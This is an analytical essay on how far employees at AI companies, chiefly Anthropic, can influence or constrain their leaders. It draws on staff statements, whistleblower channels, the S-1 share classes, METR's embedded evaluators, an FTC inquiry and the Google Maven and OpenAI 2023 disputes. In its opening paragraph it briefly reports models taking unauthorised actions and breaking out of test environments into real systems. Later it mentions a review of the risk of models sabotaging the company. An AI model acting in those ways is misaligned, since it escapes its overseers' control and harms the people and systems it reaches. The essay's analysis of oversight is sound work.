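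One decision may be connected to the statement. Nolan writes that Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. After mentioning the July letter, Nolan describes this as partly a response to growing concern. The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), describes a narrower pause. When the companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. The break-ins gave leaders ample reason to do that, regardless of what their staff had signed.

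### What current staff say about being heard

Some signatories left comments, which reveal more than their signatures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", though he didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety across the industry gets well-intentioned but brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, wrote that building things smarter than people without knowing how to control them is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

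These comments don't sound like they come from people the company has trained to be tactful. But they are about the industry, and the writers don't say whether they had raised these concerns with Anthropic's executives or what the executives did. Hadfield's comment is also compatible with Coxon's statement that he hadn't seen safety compromised, since a company can be under pressure to cut corners and resist it.

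Employees say that they argue with the company. In a public discussion in 2025, one who held equity wrote that he advocated internally for things that would be commercially costly, and that he didn't notice the value of his shares affecting him. He did not say what these things were or whether he got any of them. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best is a judgement about the company's intentions, and he didn't link it to any decision that staff had changed.

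Public testimony is more specific about the February 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy. In a long post, one employee defended the changes as right for reducing risk. He had always regarded the original policy as a first version, and was frustrated that many people saw any move towards weaker commitments as dishonourable. Staff may therefore have had some part in the decision, but if so, at least one of them favoured giving leaders more freedom.

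The same rewrite is a reason to be careful about trusting inside knowledge. A critic of the company replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. This rests on the critic's word. If it is accurate, the employees were probably sincere and knew far more about the company than he did, but they were wrong about how firmly the policy would hold, perhaps because nobody had yet tested it against something leaders badly wanted. An employee who says today that leaders would never override the safety teams could be making the same mistake.

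### Loyalty, equity and confidentiality

Current staff have better information than anyone outside, and several reasons to give a favourable account. The most obvious is that they own shares. Staff who pledge their shares to charity still have some interest in the price, and donation matching can increase that interest. In the 2025 discussion, another employee said that Anthropic matched relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' one to one, on up to a quarter.

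Suppose an early employee with shares worth $4 million pledges half to charity. If the company matches the full value three to one, the charities would get $2 million from her and $6 million from the company. If the share price halved, she would lose $1 million of her own money and the charities would lose $4 million. A selfless employee might mind that loss more than a selfish one would.

Anthropic's leaders seem aware of the problem. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate said he admitted he would not be happy. Others pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching, so the question may select partly for people who know the right answer. But if it works, it gives the company staff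 who would accept a costly pause and would be harder for a reckless executive to buy off.

Loyal employees also have a personal reason to believe that leaders listen to them. Those who stop believing it are more likely to leave, so current staff will tend to have more faith that leaders listen than the average person who has worked at the company.

Because employees have promised confidentiality, outsiders should expect vague praise from them whether staff often win disputes with leadership or never do. The lack of named decisions in employees' posts therefore tells outsiders almost nothing. Confidentiality also covers complaints, though an employee may decide that a complaint is important enough to break the promise.

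A statement therefore deserves more weight when it is specific and when it goes against the speaker's interests. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence meets both conditions fairly well, while his compliment to the company meets neither. Coxon's admission that he hadn't seen safety compromised also went against the case he was making, but he didn't have enough access for it to be decisive.

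### Who is missing

Resignations, like other public disputes, don't show which arguments staff won, and people who lost may stay, or leave without explaining why. Mills notes that researchers who resigned from other companies over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. By then an employee can afford to leave quietly, and may prefer to do so to keep her friends and her reputation as a careful scientist.

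Suppose that in one year 40 employees seriously object to something the leaders plan. Ten get their way and stay. Of the 30 who lose, ten leave, and two of those post about their reasons. The public sees two angry resignations and no successes. If all 40 had lost, and had left and posted at the same rates, the public would have seen two or three. An outsider who counts resignations can hardly tell a company where staff win a quarter of their arguments from one where they win none.

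Coxon would not even belong in that count, since he didn't describe losing an argument. Someone can resign because she objects to the direction of the whole company, staff included. The count may also miss people who gave up on persuading leaders years ago but stayed, and people who never applied because they thought the leaders were beyond persuasion.

### What a staff survey measures

A survey can reach employees who never post. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and American adults, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

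These figures show that Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than most Americans do. They would look the same whether executives accepted every staff objection or ignored them all. Executives would probably give much the same answers, so the figures also can't show how far staff and executives disagree.

Beliefs about danger are no better as a measure of power. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly severe. That is close to Hubinger's figure, though those researchers worked in many places and had very different amounts of say there. A more useful survey would ask employees whether they had objected to a decision in the past year, what they had asked for and what happened next. The answers would still measure attributed influence,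 with the biases that Dür describes.

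## Company records, outside evaluators and investigators

Anthropic almost certainly has many dated records of employees' objections and the answers they received, and it publishes a few of them. Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators and a federal regulator have also had ways to see some of the unpublished ones.

### The line for reporting breaches

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously. During the 2024 argument over severance agreements, one employee explained how he would do it. He would search the company's internal links for a two-page policy document, which linked to a reporting platform run by another firm. Anyone with the address could use the platform, so he could report from a personal device or after leaving the company. He would describe his concern, attach documents if he wanted to, and receive a random password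 so he could log in later and exchange messages.

The report went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, who was then Sam McCandlish. Someone who didn't trust the officer could send it to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei handled such reports. A reader objected that a complaint about the chief executive would then go to his sister. The employee said he would be comfortable with that, but he saw the problem and promised to suggest adding another director. By October 2026 Daniela Amodei was chairing the board, according to Anthropic's share registration document.

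He also wrote that he would normally raise a concern in a Slack channel, as colleagues occasionally did when they wanted to check something. If most people do the same, the anonymous line receives only complaints that people were afraid to make openly or had already made elsewhere without success. When only one person could have written an anonymous report, the only remedy he saw was a firm promise not to retaliate.

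Under the version of the scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the company was to investigate reports and document any corrective action, and the officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. The company's published reporting policy also allows informal questions.

Anthropic probably has a count of the reports from staff and a list of their outcomes, but it doesn't appear to have published either. It has admitted to small breaches, such as finishing one set of model tests three days late, but did not say whether an employee had reported them.

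Even a published count of employee reports would be hard to interpret. A year with no reports could mean that the company kept its promises, that employees were afraid to report, or that they settled their concerns informally on Slack. Outsiders would learn more from the number of reports that led executives to change a decision they had already made.

The line also covers only breaches of the written policy, so employees can't use it to report that the policy itself is too weak. When Anthropic turned some of its commitments into goals in February 2026, it presumably reduced the number of decisions that anyone could report as a breach.

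### Staff opinion in a safety decision

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on tests and risks, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes a decision in which staff opinion had a formal role.

At the time, the scaling policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, because it scored near the top of most of them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. The main result was that none of the 16 thought so.

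That was the count after a second round of questions. In the first round, five of the 16 gave answers suggesting that the model already was such a replacement, or soon could be. Some of their other answers didn't fit with this, as when a respondent also doubted that the model could handle a week-long task with human help. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of a different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection.

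The five may well have misread the question. But Anthropic's account describes follow-up only with people whose answers pointed towards the threshold. If two of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would have missed it. An employee may also feel some pressure to reconsider an inconvenient answer when a colleague asks about it, however politely. Outsiders know about the second round only because Anthropic described it in the card, which a company that wanted to hide the disagreement would not have done.

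The survey gave employees more formal weight in a safety decision than anything else Anthropic has published. But it asked them for a factual judgement, and someone could answer "no" and still think the company should not release the model. The answers may also have mattered less than they seem to. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to argue in writing that the risk from the model pursuing its own goals was under control, and the company had already decided to write such reports for new frontier models. If all five had stood by their first answers, the main effect might have been a paragraph in the system card that was more awkward for the company.

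Anthropic has also let one of its own teams publish a review of its work. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company from within, along with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for holes in the company's safety arguments. METR, an outside testing organisation, published another review. Both reviews broadly accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. The models it covered were already on sale, so the reviewers couldn't have changed those releases. A similar review completed before a release and followed by a change of plan would be strong evidence of influence.

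### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic filed an S-1 on 26 October 2026. This is the registration statement a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the American public. It is the fullest public account of formal power at Anthropic, and that power is split among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
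| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
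| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the new founders' class. The Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the vote however many other shares the company issues. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the vote.

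The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. While all seven are there, an employee who wanted them to use the share against the chief executive would need to win over at least four, and two of the seven are the Amodeis.

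Anthropic warns in the filing that ordinary (Class A) shareholders will generally not be able to affect the outcome of any vote, so employees who own Class A stock can't use it to outvote their managers.

None of these votes determines who may release a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *As Anthropic Goes Public* that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI's arrangements are clearer. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. At Anthropic, trust-appointed directors could presumably stop a release by instructing or replacing the chief executive, but an employee who objects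 to a release can't turn to a named body with explicit power to block it.

A vacancy can also cost the trust its board majority. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post on the charter in force before the listing, found that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others, so the trust's directors could not outvote the rest until the trust filled the seat. The chief executive would break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

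### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If he is right, employees have a formal vote on one of the most important questions about control of the company.

The S-1's cover doesn't list the limited matters on which employees' Class E stock can vote. Popular AI describes them as specified protections, which would fit a vote on changes to the trust's powers. Anthropic has said for years that very large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. Some outsiders worried that Amazon and Google might own enough stock to do this. Giving that vote to founders and employees would remove the worry.

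However, the charter that loops examined had no clause letting other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't help them here either, because it doesn't extend to the directors the trust elects.

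Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible, especially if "overrule" means changing the trust's powers rather than reversing its individual choices. How much it matters to staff depends on the size of the majority required and how the company divides Class E votes among employees.

If he is right that an override needs both groups, employees could block the founders from weakening the trust, but they couldn't overrule the founders or change the trust without them. Suppose the trust's directors tried to replace Dario Amodei and the founders responded by trying to strip the trust of its powers. Employees who trusted the outside directors more could defeat the attempt by voting no. Employees loyal to Amodei could instead vote yes, using their power to help leadership remove the strongest formal check on him.

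A vote of this kind would also leave a better record than almost anything else employees do. Listed companies must report the results of shareholder votes within four business days, including the numbers for and against, so the public could see for the first time how many of Anthropic's employees opposed their leaders on a specific question. But founders who expected to lose would probably not call the vote, so the first result outsiders see is likely to be one the founders won.

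### What legal liability adds

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a registration statement that contains a materially false statement or omits something needed to keep it from misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who sign and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. A false description of the founders' voting rights would be very expensive, so outsiders can rely on that part of the S-1 much more than on a blog post.

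Company accounts can also confirm what employees say in public, such as one employee's statement that Anthropic matches staff donations of equity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes updated accounts that include $2.0 billion of charges for the donation matching programme in the third quarter alone. The charge doesn't prove the exact ratios the employee gave, but it shows that the programme is very large.

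According to the same accounts, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. In the earlier game, leaders dropped a plan worth 10 when they expected to lose 12 from resistance. A training run on computers the company must pay for anyway is worth far more to its leaders than a routine product launch, so employees with enough power to stop the launch might have far too little to stop the training run.

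The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of, because shareholders can't easily sue over a loss they were warned about. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Companies selling shares almost always warn that they depend on skilled people who might leave, and Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing has a section headed "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". Such a warning would appear whether or not employees had ever forced a change of plan, so it is almost no evidence either way.

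Anthropic tells investors that concern about catastrophic or existential risks from AI exists even "within our organization". It thereby formally acknowledges that some employees are worried, but the phrase doesn't distinguish them from their leaders. Amodei himself has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

The filing also warns that Anthropic could lose sight of some of its own operations as Claude takes over more of its coding and research, including safety research. That could limit employees' ability to object, because an engineer who no longer understands how a system works is less likely to notice a decision she would have opposed.

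Boilerplate can also hide whether something has already happened. "We may lose key employees" is true both before and after a mass resignation. American courts have sometimes let investors sue over this, as in a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had described security problems as a possibility after it had found one. But the omission has to be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and an argument over a release date probably isn't. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day. If staff delayed a product that brought in a tenth of that by two weeks, the company would lose about $260 million, or 1.5 percent of the quarter's revenue, and its lawyers could reasonably leave the delay out.

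The company was also writing for investors. Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later its spokesperson told Axios that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Either account may be the more accurate one, but the company sounded more cautious to journalists than to investors, so outsiders have a reason to check what it does when caution requires sacrifices.

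Comparing successive versions of the filing reveals more than reading one. The amendment of 2 November added a warning, based on internal estimates and absent from the October version, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the scaling policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Researchers could have insisted on the warning, lawyers could have added it when new estimates came in, or the Commission's staff could have asked for it. The Commission normally publishes its staff's letters to a company, with the replies, no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. The public should be able to read any such letters from the second half of December 2026 and see whether the staff asked for the warning.

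Now that it is listed, Anthropic must also explain some departures. When a director resigns over a disagreement about a listed company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement publicly within days. If a trust-appointed director took up the staff's objections, lost and quit in protest, there would be a public record of the dispute. Before the listing, outsiders could only presume that the director who left in May had a conflict of interest. The rule doesn't cover researchers, so someone like Sharma can still leave without the company having to give a reason.

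### METR's six evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access to the company similar to an employee's. METR can publish reports that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic will keep using embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If so, embedding evaluators is one of the few burdensome safety measures that don't depend on rivals, and the evaluators' reports will matter more.

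These evaluators could in principle fill the largest gap in the public record. An evaluator who reads internal channels every day can see a plan before anyone objects to it, note who complained and when, and check whether the plan changed. Unlike a journalist with two dozen sources, she can also see the plans that nobody opposed and so begin to estimate how often leaders would have been cautious anyway, which is the second of Dahl's two probabilities.

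But METR's expertise is in testing whether AI models are dangerous. Its announced role apparently doesn't include examining how executives respond to staff objections, and METR might reasonably think that studying office politics would lose it the trust it needs for its main work. There are also only six people among more than 2,500 employees, so they can read about far more discussions than they can attend. If an executive drops a plan over dinner because he expects a fight, they will have no record of it.

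The right to redact could matter most here. A company can ask to remove a security detail without damaging a report on a model's abilities. But in a report on a dispute, the confidential details would be who proposed what, who objected, and how the executive replied, and little would be left without them. The report's usefulness would depend largely on whether Anthropic counts removing private deliberations as a narrow redaction, and on whether readers can see where it has cut something.

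Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. But METR has an advantage in openness, because examiners' findings are normally confidential.

Resident examiners have a mixed record. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its pre-crisis supervision, and the reviewer, David Beim, found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and later released secret recordings of her colleagues. She argued that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The six evaluators will eat lunch with Anthropic's researchers and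 may want to work there, so similar pressures could arise without anyone behaving badly.

Employees could gain a new way to raise concerns, since a worried engineer can talk to someone at METR who already has access to the same documents. The terms METR accepted presumably determine whether she can do so without breaking her confidentiality agreement. Leaders may also act more carefully when they know that METR is watching, so outsiders might credit the staff for a decision that improved because of the evaluators.

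In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication. If METR eventually describes how OpenAI and Anthropic handled similar objections, outsiders could compare them, which they can't do using the companies' system cards. As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have used its new access to publish anything about a dispute between Anthropic's staff and executives.

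### The Federal Trade Commission

METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, which the Federal Trade Commission can compel. The agency, which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the inquiry had begun in the summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

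Investigators can subpoena private messages that confidentiality agreements keep from the public, and they can question witnesses under oath, when lying is a crime. They are the only outsiders who can both ask an executive whether researchers objected to a release and compare the answer with what the researchers wrote at the time.

The agency, though, is investigating whether the company misled or harmed consumers, so it has little reason to ask whether staff are influential. The most useful document for its purpose is a warning from an employee that executives received and ignored, because it shows that they knew about a problem. A warning they acted on mainly helps the company's defence. The documents that become public are therefore likely to overrepresent the arguments staff lost, even though the agency can see both kinds of warning.

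The agency's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon shows what can become public. It accused the company of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. The agency alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have helped customers because they would have cost the company money, and it quoted internal documents in which employees discussed the problem. Much of this was blacked out at first, and more became public months later. Amazon paid $2.5 billion to settle in 2025.

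That complaint shows that some employees saw the problem and that leaders resisted fixing it, but not how many other harmful designs employees had already talked their managers out of. Those designs never reached a customer, so the agency couldn't have sued over them.

The Amazon investigation took more than two years to lead to a lawsuit. If the Anthropic inquiry took as long, a complaint would come in late 2028 or later. The agency generally keeps documents it compels others to hand over confidential unless it brings a case, and it closes many inquiries without one. Even a settlement might come with only a short complaint and no admission of fault.

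So far the public knows roughly what the agency has demanded, but neither the documents nor any testimony has been released. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. If it changes a model while the inquiry is open, pressure from the regulator will be an obvious explanation, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether employees had already asked for the same change.

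## Cases at other companies where staff changed a decision

The Federal Trade Commission may be collecting Anthropic's internal messages, but the public can't read them. Leaks and a lawsuit have made public many internal messages from two older disputes, at Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023. In both, leaders reversed a decision after employees publicly demanded that they do so.

### Google and Project Maven

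In September 2017 Google won an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its involvement by working through a contractor in Virginia. News of the contract spread among employees in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a company meeting. Employees wrote to the chief executive asking him to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,100 had signed by 4 April, according to The Washington Times (2018). Google replied that most of them had signed before it could explain the work, which it called "non-offensive" (New York Times, partly reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*). In May, Gizmodo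 (2018) counted nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Its reporter thought the pressure had done little to change the company's position.

On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). People at the meeting said she told them the backlash had been bad for the company (Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018)).

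The best evidence that staff changed Google's decision is a set of leaked emails that show what the company was planning before anyone objected. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published them the day before Greene's announcement. In the emails, written the previous September, Google's defence sales team put the company's share of the contract at $15 million over 18 months. The team expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year, and tied it to a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Without the emails, an outsider might have thought that Google gave up very little, because Greene had told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

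The concession was still small for Google, since even $250 million would have been about 0.2 percent of its parent company's 2017 revenue. Google withdrew from the competition for the larger contract that October, citing both its new ethical principles and government certifications it lacked, so outsiders can't tell how much staff influenced that decision.

It is still debatable how much of the Maven reversal was due to staff and how much to bad publicity. Fei-Fei Li, then the cloud division's chief scientist, had warned in the leaked emails that the contract was "red meat to the media", five months before the revolt. More than 700 academics also signed a letter against it. By "backlash", Greene could have meant the staff revolt, the press coverage or the academics' letter. But employees supplied much of the story, and without them the press would probably have lost interest in a small contract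 within weeks. Staff very likely did constrain Google's leaders, mostly by embarrassing them, since a dozen resignations from a workforce of about 85,000 could hardly have slowed the company's work.

Employees got less than they had asked for. Google worked on Maven until the contract ended and did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts. The Intercept (2019) later obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another company would take over the project and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

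### Whether the Maven constraint lasted

The protest also led to a general policy. In June 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics). *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, traces the principles directly to the outcry over Maven.

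Google removed both pledges on 4 February 2025, a little under seven years later and weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", essentially the terms Anthropic had refused. About 600 employees had asked the chief executive to block such a deal (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon*, 2026). Roughly a thousand had signed the request by early May, but Google told staff it "proudly" worked with the military.

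In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google's Pentagon contract from inside DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and it then signed quietly. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the contract (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She resigned in October, and the contract remains in place.

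*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the second protest failed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

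Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026. Rivals had accepted similar terms, and the government had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for rejecting them. The plan had become more valuable to Google's leaders, and staff resistance had become easier to ignore. Nobody can say which change decided the matter, and either would have been enough in the earlier game between leaders and staff. Staff did win in 2018, but their victory may also have taught Google's executives how to avoid another defeat.

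### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his board seat and quit. The head of research and a handful of others also quit. GeekWire, drawing on more than 200 court documents, reports that the board gave Mira Murati, its choice for interim chief executive, less than a day's notice. Microsoft, the largest investor, was told 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was.

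On Sunday night Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, told employees that Altman would not return. Dozens of them announced internally that they were quitting (Efrati, *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then said publicly that his company would hire Altman and his team.

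In a letter that began circulating on Monday, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless OpenAI's directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures that day. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), reported that a majority of the 770 employees had signed, but could not confirm that every name was genuine. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) put the count at 747 of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed. A person close to the talks said the remaining directors were prepared to find out whether employees would really leave.

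The directors who had fired Sam Altman gave way the next night. He returned as OpenAI's chief executive under a new board that included only one of them, Adam D'Angelo.

Microsoft had made the threat to leave believable. Over the weekend it prepared a new subsidiary for OpenAI's staff, and Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that he had expected to spend roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That would have averaged about $32 million each if all 770 had moved, so they had much less to lose by resigning than most workers who threaten to do it.

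### What the OpenAI testimony added

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, and several participants testified under oath. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

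That is unusually direct evidence of constraint. A board member testified that he changed sides because of what would otherwise happen to the company, and the main consequence would have been a mass departure of staff. He didn't say that the staff had persuaded him Altman was honest. But he had only one of four votes. By his account, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered in effect that this could be consistent with its mission. A threat to destroy the company has little effect on a director who could accept that outcome, so it remains unclear exactly what moved the others.

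Investor pressure is one possible explanation for the board's reversal. Venture funds were considering legal action, and Thrive Capital was working to bring Altman back. GeekWire also describes text messages in which Nadella and another Microsoft executive rejected possible directors for the new board, although Microsoft had no seat on it. But investors had been pressing all weekend when the board turned Altman away on Sunday, and it gave way only after almost all the staff had signed the letter. The letter probably mattered a great deal, but it would have been a much weaker threat without Microsoft's offer.

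The signatories' motives are harder to establish. They may have believed in Altman, or thought the board had acted incompetently, as the letter claimed. They also had a lot of money at stake. A planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt, and OpenAI's collapse would have made the shares nearly worthless. Sutskever has testified that he wasn't worried about his own equity, but his testimony doesn't show what the other 746 were thinking. Some may also have been uncomfortable holding out, as all but 23 employees had signed by Monday evening.

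Executives also helped shape opinion. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). If the reports were accurate, Altman and Brockman were partly behind the revolt that was meant to help them.

OpenAI's staff constrained the board, but in doing so they removed a check on the chief executive, so the case doesn't show employees acting as one. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. She also testified that the company later disbanded two teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI.

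If the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dismissed Dario Amodei, employees loyal to him could fight back without a shareholder vote. They could threaten to follow him to another company, as OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman, and a rival or an investor would very likely offer to pay for the move.

### What the two cases share

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Known earlier decision | Google had signed the contract and expected it to grow | The board had fired Altman |
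| Public demand | Letter from more than 4,000 employees | Letter from 747 of 770 employees |
| Means of leaving | About a dozen resigned, and engineers could easily find other work | Microsoft offered jobs to all |
| Time from letter to reversal | About eight weeks | About two days |
| Later evidence | Leaked emails and accounts of meetings | Court filings and sworn testimony |

The earlier decision matters most. Outsiders usually have to guess what leaders would have done if staff had not objected. Here the leaders had made their decision before staff objected and defended it after the first complaints, so it is hard to argue that they had wanted the opposite all along.

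The short interval also helps, because it leaves less time for other causes. Little happened in OpenAI's two days apart from the letter, Microsoft's offer and the investors' pressure. Google's eight weeks included an academic campaign and steady news coverage, which is partly why publicity remains another plausible explanation there.

Emails that came out later showed that Google was giving up more than it had admitted. Later testimony made the revolt at OpenAI look less spontaneous, and Microsoft's role more important, than they had seemed in 2023.

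### Why the lack of a similar case at Anthropic proves little

Both disputes became famous because the leaders misjudged their staff. In emails published by The Intercept, Google's executives worried about journalists, and OpenAI's directors consulted almost nobody before they acted. If the leaders had foreseen the reaction, there might have been no staff letters for outsiders to count as evidence.

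Anthropic has had no known revolt on this scale, which could mean that its staff have a lot of influence, have little, or agree with their leaders. Several companies faced the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use within a few months, so their responses can be compared. Google's leaders accepted, and hundreds of employees protested. OpenAI's leaders accepted too. After dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Amodei refused, so nobody learned what Anthropic's employees would have done if he had signed.

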